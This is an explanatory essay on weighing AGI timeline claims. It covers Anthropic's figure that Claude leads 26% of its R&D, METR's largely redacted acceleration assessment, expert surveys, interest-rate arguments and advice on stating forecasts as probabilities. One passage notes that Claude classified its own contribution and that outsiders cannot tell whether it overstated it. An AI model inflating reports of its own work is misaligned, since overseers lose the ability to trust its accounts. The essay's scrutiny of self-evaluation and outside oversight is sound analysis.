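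A company also cannot edit a score that someone else publishes. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found five altered figures. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. There may be an innocent explanation, but a reader who saw only one copy of the page would not have known it had changed.

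### How much of its own research does Claude do?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, no human involvement. "Leads" is level 4, where Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was at level 5, but more than 90% was at level 3 or above, which includes tasks where Claude does large portions under close direction.

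Anthropic built this index from Slack messages and other internal records. An agent based on Claude classified 15,000 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, so Claude was in effect evaluating its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Nobody outside the company can tell from the published figure whether Claude overstated its contribution.

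The share of tasks that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the other 74% would take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude's help with the remaining tasks would raise that number, and the time people spend supervising Claude would lower it.

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had written in its August risk report that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read both versions and calculated from the private one that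 a leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public wording is consistent with a factor of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed from it that the figure was so close to 2.

### An outside assessment with most of the evidence removed

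METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, on an investigation inside Anthropic. It drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff, and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

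Most of the published case for faster progress comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 that index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own cautions that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer.

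In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, reporting that they were around 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company. If half the time on a project went to work that people now do 12 times as fast, and the other half to waiting for experiments to run, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

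METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, so METR's central estimate is compatible with Anthropic's claim in August that AI had not yet doubled the company's research speed. But the uncertainty is large, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold that its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic promised in November to publish its own analysis of where it stands.

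Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic also refused a small number of requests for data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be a good reason for the redactions, but they leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

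METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it only because they were looking for it. Anthropic allowed METR to publish a finding that made Anthropic's August report look too reassuring. However, the assessment came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may well have welcomed news of faster progress.

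Mowshowitz also notes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress hasn't changed. The acceleration is clearer when unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't test those. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would help here, including the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of labour. Accountants could check that share without asking Claude or its users for their opinions, though it would also rise if a company just bought more computers.

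### What outside evaluators can measure

METR's best-known measurement is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Outsiders can use it to check general claims that AI is improving quickly. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Outsiders therefore can't use METR's chart to check an executive's claim that a model can now do a month's work.

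The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. It can test whether a model can carry out a simulated cyberattack, which is a useful check on a company's warnings about hacking. But it depends on companies for early access, and a test of one model can't establish when a later one will be able to do most intellectual work.

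Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has promised to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. Much of the benefit to outsiders will depend on whether those evaluators can publish evidence that Anthropic would prefer to keep private.

### Experts with less at stake

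Researchers who don't run AI companies have less to gain from saying that AGI is near. Three large surveys have asked such people about it, but their questions differed greatly. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* in March 2025, with answers from 475 people, most of them academics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of its expert panel.

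| Survey | When asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | Will scaling up current AI approaches produce AGI? | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | When is there a 50% chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | When is there a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation? | 2116 |
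| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | If most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, when will that be? | 2050 |

The AAAI result isn't a forecast of a date, because AGI could also come from new methods.

The AI Impacts survey's dates for automating all tasks and all occupations are 69 years apart, although they should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Answers that depend so much on wording and timing can't be precise estimates, and several milestones had already arrived earlier than respondents to the 2022 survey predicted.

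The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a demanding standard for AGI, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

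There is little evidence that people in industry generally expect AGI sooner than academics do. When the institute introduced its panel in November 2025, it found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists, though the median expert expected much slower progress than the leaders of the top AI companies did. But "industry professionals" is a broad group, and nobody seems to have published a representative survey of when staff at OpenAI or Anthropic expect AGI. People who believe AGI is near are more likely to apply to those companies.

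All three surveys took place before the release of GPT-6 Astra. They show that a forecast of AGI within two or three years was far from the typical expert view, but the experts' own errors make this weak evidence against such a forecast.

### Interest rates as a test of belief

Investors can lose a lot of money if they are wrong, whereas survey respondents lose nothing. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would rise. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. In both cases, lenders would demand more interest.

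In a standard model, the real interest rate is roughly *ρ* + *θg* + *x*. *ρ* measures people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and *x* is the yearly chance of extinction. If *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Expected growth of 10% would raise it to 11%. If growth stayed at 2%, a 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 8%.

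Long-term real interest rates were low when the three economists wrote, so they concluded that markets did not expect such AI within the next thirty years. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, supports the argument with data from many countries, in which higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple economic model, this means investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Perhaps the releases disappointed them, but with few releases to study, it is hard to rule out the effects of other news.

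Some people might respond to the prospect of AGI by saving more because they fear losing their jobs, which could push interest rates down. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which the wages workers lose to AI go to whoever is wealthy when it arrives. People in the model compete to build up wealth, but one-year interest rates still rise, to between 10 and 16% in the main scenarios, compared with about 3% without that competition.

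A more serious problem is that the effect of a modest chance of AGI on interest rates might be too small to detect. If investors saw a 10% chance that growth would jump from 2% to 10%, average expected growth would be 2.8%, and the rate in the example would rise by only about 0.8 percentage points. Government borrowing and central banks can easily move rates that much. Real rates rose sharply in 2022, when central banks were fighting inflation, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors had begun to expect AGI.

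Investors who think the market is wrong may also be slow to correct it. A bet on higher rates may take years to pay off, and they will never collect if AI kills everyone. Chow and his co-authors reply that such a bet would pay as soon as other investors changed their minds, which could happen long before AGI arrived. Even so, most bond investors know no more about unreleased models than the rest of the public, and much of what they know comes from the companies.

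## How should someone who believes AGI is near say so?

People who think AGI may arrive within a few years disagree about how to tell everyone else. Some want to stress how unsure they are, because they will lose credibility if they confidently name a date and AGI hasn't arrived by then. Others reply that hedged language doesn't persuade politicians or the public. Experiments with weather warnings and official statistics suggest that giving a probability together with a recommendation works fairly well, but none of them was about AGI.

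### The argument for hedging and the reply

The writer who searched for failed predictions of AI catastrophe and found none still feared that people who warn about AI would soon lose credibility. The writer advised them to emphasise their uncertainty about dates, and advised anyone proposing strict rules to say that the rules guard against a possible disaster, not a certain one. The writer also recommended putting less effort into predicting when AGI will arrive and more into planning for it to arrive early, since people who make fewer and less specific forecasts are harder to accuse of crying wolf.

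One reader answered that urgent political action is very hard to get if campaigners hedge everything they say. The reader thought overconfident campaigners would lose credibility only with technical experts, while the public and regulators were the people who mattered now. The reader concluded that short public messages could be confident, as long as the details were available to anyone who wanted them.

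But regulators take advice from technical experts, and the articles that cited old predictions against Jacob Coxon were written for the general public. A campaigner who sounds certain in public and doubtful among experts also fails the test of telling every audience the same thing.

The same reader made a better argument, that hedging can be dishonest. The reader put the chance of doom at about 90% if AGI is built, and saw no reason to sound less sure than that. But this estimate is about what AGI would do, while the article's advice was mainly about when it will arrive. Someone who is confident about the danger but very unsure of the date can say both.

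The reader also complained that many people would accept a 10% chance of extinction. Another reader suggested that such people might simply have different values, such as caring less about the distant future. In the cost-loss rule's terms, they may agree with the first reader about the probability but disagree about the size of the loss. More confident wording wouldn't settle that disagreement.

Hedged statements sometimes get attention. Coxon said only that AI "could" kill everyone, yet his warning led the news, and calls for a ban on superintelligence followed. Nobody knows whether a more confident warning would have achieved more.

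### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the writers of the report averaged 4.55 with the single figure, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the verbal hedge.

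Across the four experiments that ran outside a news site, a range lowered trust in the source by only 0.03 standard deviations, while a verbal hedge lowered it by 0.21. Even the hedge's effect is small. A typical person who read the hedge trusted the source less than about 58% of those who read no hedge did. Trust in the figure itself fell more, by 0.15 standard deviations with a range and 0.55 with a hedge. People also thought the figure was more uncertain when they read a hedge than when they read a range, so vague words may convey more doubt than the speaker intends.

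The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Giving a range of 3.7% to 4.1% alongside the reported rate of 3.9% had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians. In an experiment on immigration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they seemed to react to the stated uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

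AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes from a study by van der Bles and colleagues that expressing uncertainty to the public in numbers "is fine". That is reasonable for official statistics, but the study covered only facts about the past and present, and participants never learned that a figure had been wrong. It therefore doesn't show what happens to trust after a predicted date for AGI passes, which anyone making such a prediction needs to know.

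### Putting a number on a warning

In weather experiments, participants see the outcome. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) had 398 students decide 130 times whether schools should close for snow. Some saw only the predicted depth, and others also saw the chance of six inches or more. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 17% in the first group and 13% in the second. Stating a probability therefore slightly reduced the trust lost to forecast errors, much as it improved compliance in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting game.

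Stating a forecast as a probability does not fully protect the forecaster's credibility after a false alarm. *Weathering Climate Change* describes an experiment in which farmers played a game for money using probabilistic weather forecasts. Those who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecasting service.

Giving people a probability can also make them less cautious. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues had 489 students decide whether to shelter from 40 simulated storms, each with seven forecast updates. Students who saw the usual tornado "watches" and "warnings" took shelter 37% of the time, while those who saw a percentage did so 26% of the time. The students who saw percentages made better decisions, because many of the other group's extra trips to the shelter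 weren't worth making. When the true chance of a tornado was between 25 and 40%, students overestimated it by an average of 34 percentage points with the usual alerts and 18 with percentages.

The complaint that hedged warnings move people less is partly true. But the ordinary warnings seem to have had more effect on students partly because the students misunderstood the risk.

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) found the opposite effect. In one version of their game, students could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. The loss occurred half the time on average, so without a forecast the best choice was to take the risk. When the chance of a loss rose above 75%, paying was the better choice. The table shows how often students made the better choice.

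| Information | Better to pay | Better to take the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 86% |
| Probability only | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

Advice given on its own worked well when it told students to do what they would have done anyway, but much less well when it told them to do something unusual and expensive. False alarms made students less likely to follow the second kind of advice, and this effect was larger when they saw no probability. In a second study, explaining how the advice had been worked out didn't solve the problem.

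The two experiments' results may differ because of the size of the probabilities students saw. In Bolton and Katok's game, a student who should pay saw a probability above 75%, which sounds alarming. In the tornado experiment, a student who should shelter saw 25 to 40%, which can sound reassuring even when it justifies action. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance of AGI within two years should therefore state that chance and explain what action it justifies.

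### Rewriting "AGI by 2028"

"AGI by 2028" gives listeners very little to check. It doesn't define AGI, and "by 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. Suppose the speaker actually thinks the chance is 30%. A fuller version, with invented numbers, might read:

> There is a 30% chance that by 31 December 2028 an AI system will outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A named panel of outside experts will judge whether this has happened. I will publish a new estimate on 31 December 2027. If by then a system has completed, without help, half of the month-long software and research projects set by an outside evaluator, I will raise my estimate to 49%. If none has, I will lower it to 7%.

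The revised figures come from the speaker's own assumptions. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and a system would pass the test in time in 90% of cases where AGI arrives by then and 40% of cases where it doesn't. In 1,000 such cases, AGI arrives in 300, and a system passes the test in 270 of those. A system also passes in 280 of the other 700. After a pass, the chance of AGI is therefore 270 out of 550, or 49%. After a failure, it is 30 out of 450, or about 7%.

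| Statement | What listeners can check at the end of 2027 | If there is no AGI by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI by 2028" | Nothing, unless it meant before 2028 | It failed, but the speaker can pick an easier definition |
| "AGI could come soon, but it's very uncertain" | Nothing | The speaker can say the same again |
| The fuller version | The test result and the promised revision | The forecast gets a score, on a definition fixed in advance |

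If AGI doesn't arrive, a 30% forecast that it would gets a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 1.00 for a 100% forecast and 0.0025 for a 5% forecast. Lower scores are better, so the result should count slightly against the person who said 30%.

The fuller version is too long for a headline, so a journalist may shorten it to "AGI by 2028". "A 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2028" is almost as short and keeps the most important qualification. Still, one reader of the forum article complained that many people treat any stated probability as a confident prediction. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2029, which the speaker considers 70% likely, those people may say the prediction failed.

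### Plans that don't require a date

A speaker can also argue for precautions that make sense if AGI might be near, without claiming that it is. The forum writer pointed out that plans for 2027 and 2028 would hardly differ, so arguing over which year is right achieves little.

People who disagree about how soon AGI will arrive can agree most easily on cheap precautions. Suppose that placing outside evaluators in every leading laboratory costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if AGI arrived by the end of 2028. That is worthwhile if the chance of AGI by then is above 1%, so someone who says 5% and someone who says 30% can both support it. If a long pause would prevent the same damage but cost $20 billion, the chance would have to be above 20%, and the two people would disagree again, so anyone who asks for expensive measures has to defend a probability.

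People who avoid forecasts also leave no record for others to judge, but they may have a personal incentive to avoid them. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models an analyst who cares about reputation and chooses when to make a prediction. In the model, any prediction damages the analyst's reputation in the short run, and a late one damages it more, while staying silent gradually improves it. If AI forecasters face similar incentives, some who believe AGI is near will keep quiet, and the public will hear less of what they know.

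Proposals without dates can also draw accusations of crying wolf. The Future Society predicted no catastrophe, but people still cited its proposed limits as a false alarm.

### Naming the signs in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected people to dispute any sign of AGI short of AGI itself. Naming a sign in advance won't end that dispute, but it does commit the person who named it. To be consistent, someone who would be more worried after a pass must be less worried after a failure, because the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the present one. In the example above, the speaker thinks a pass has a 55% chance, and 55% of 49 plus 45% of 7 is about 30, the present estimate.

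One risk is that opponents will quote the 7% if the test goes badly, even if the speaker later thinks the test was poor. That risk also makes the promise informative, since a campaigner who only wanted to cause alarm wouldn't take it.

Choosing a good test is also hard. Someone who had promised to raise the alarm when a model reached 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would have faced an argument in September 2026 over whether the model had reached it, because GPT-6 Astra passed that mark with one piece of test software but not the other. Companies may also train their models for a well-known test, which would make a pass less informative. A speaker can reduce these problems by naming the software and relying on the evaluator to keep the tasks secret.

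### Publishing revisions

Readers may see a revised forecast as a sign of honesty or of failure. In Burgeno and Joslyn's experiment, students saw forecasts on Monday and Tuesday for Wednesday's snow. They trusted the forecasts slightly more when the two differed. Each inch of difference cut the odds of a lower trust rating by about 7%. This surprised the researchers, whose earlier experiments had found that revisions reduced trust, though less than errors did. Larger revisions tended to come before a high chance of heavy snow, so students may have valued them as useful news.

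A revised snow forecast can be checked a day later, but AGI forecasters may revise their estimates for years before anyone learns which was best. When AI 2027 moved its dates later and then earlier again, readers could see that as a response to new evidence or as guesswork. Publishing each old estimate next to the new one, with the reason for the change, would at least let readers decide which it was.

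A date that keeps moving later looks especially bad, but the forecaster's opinion may not have changed. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. That makes the chance of arrival within seven years 52%, so in 2026 she gives 2033 as the year by which AGI is more likely than not. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2027 and she still sees a 10% yearly chance, she will say 2034. I. J. Good's date moved twice as fast, by sixteen years in eight, so he must have become less optimistic. The forecaster with the 10% estimate can show that she hasn't changed her mind by publishing the yearly chance along with the date.
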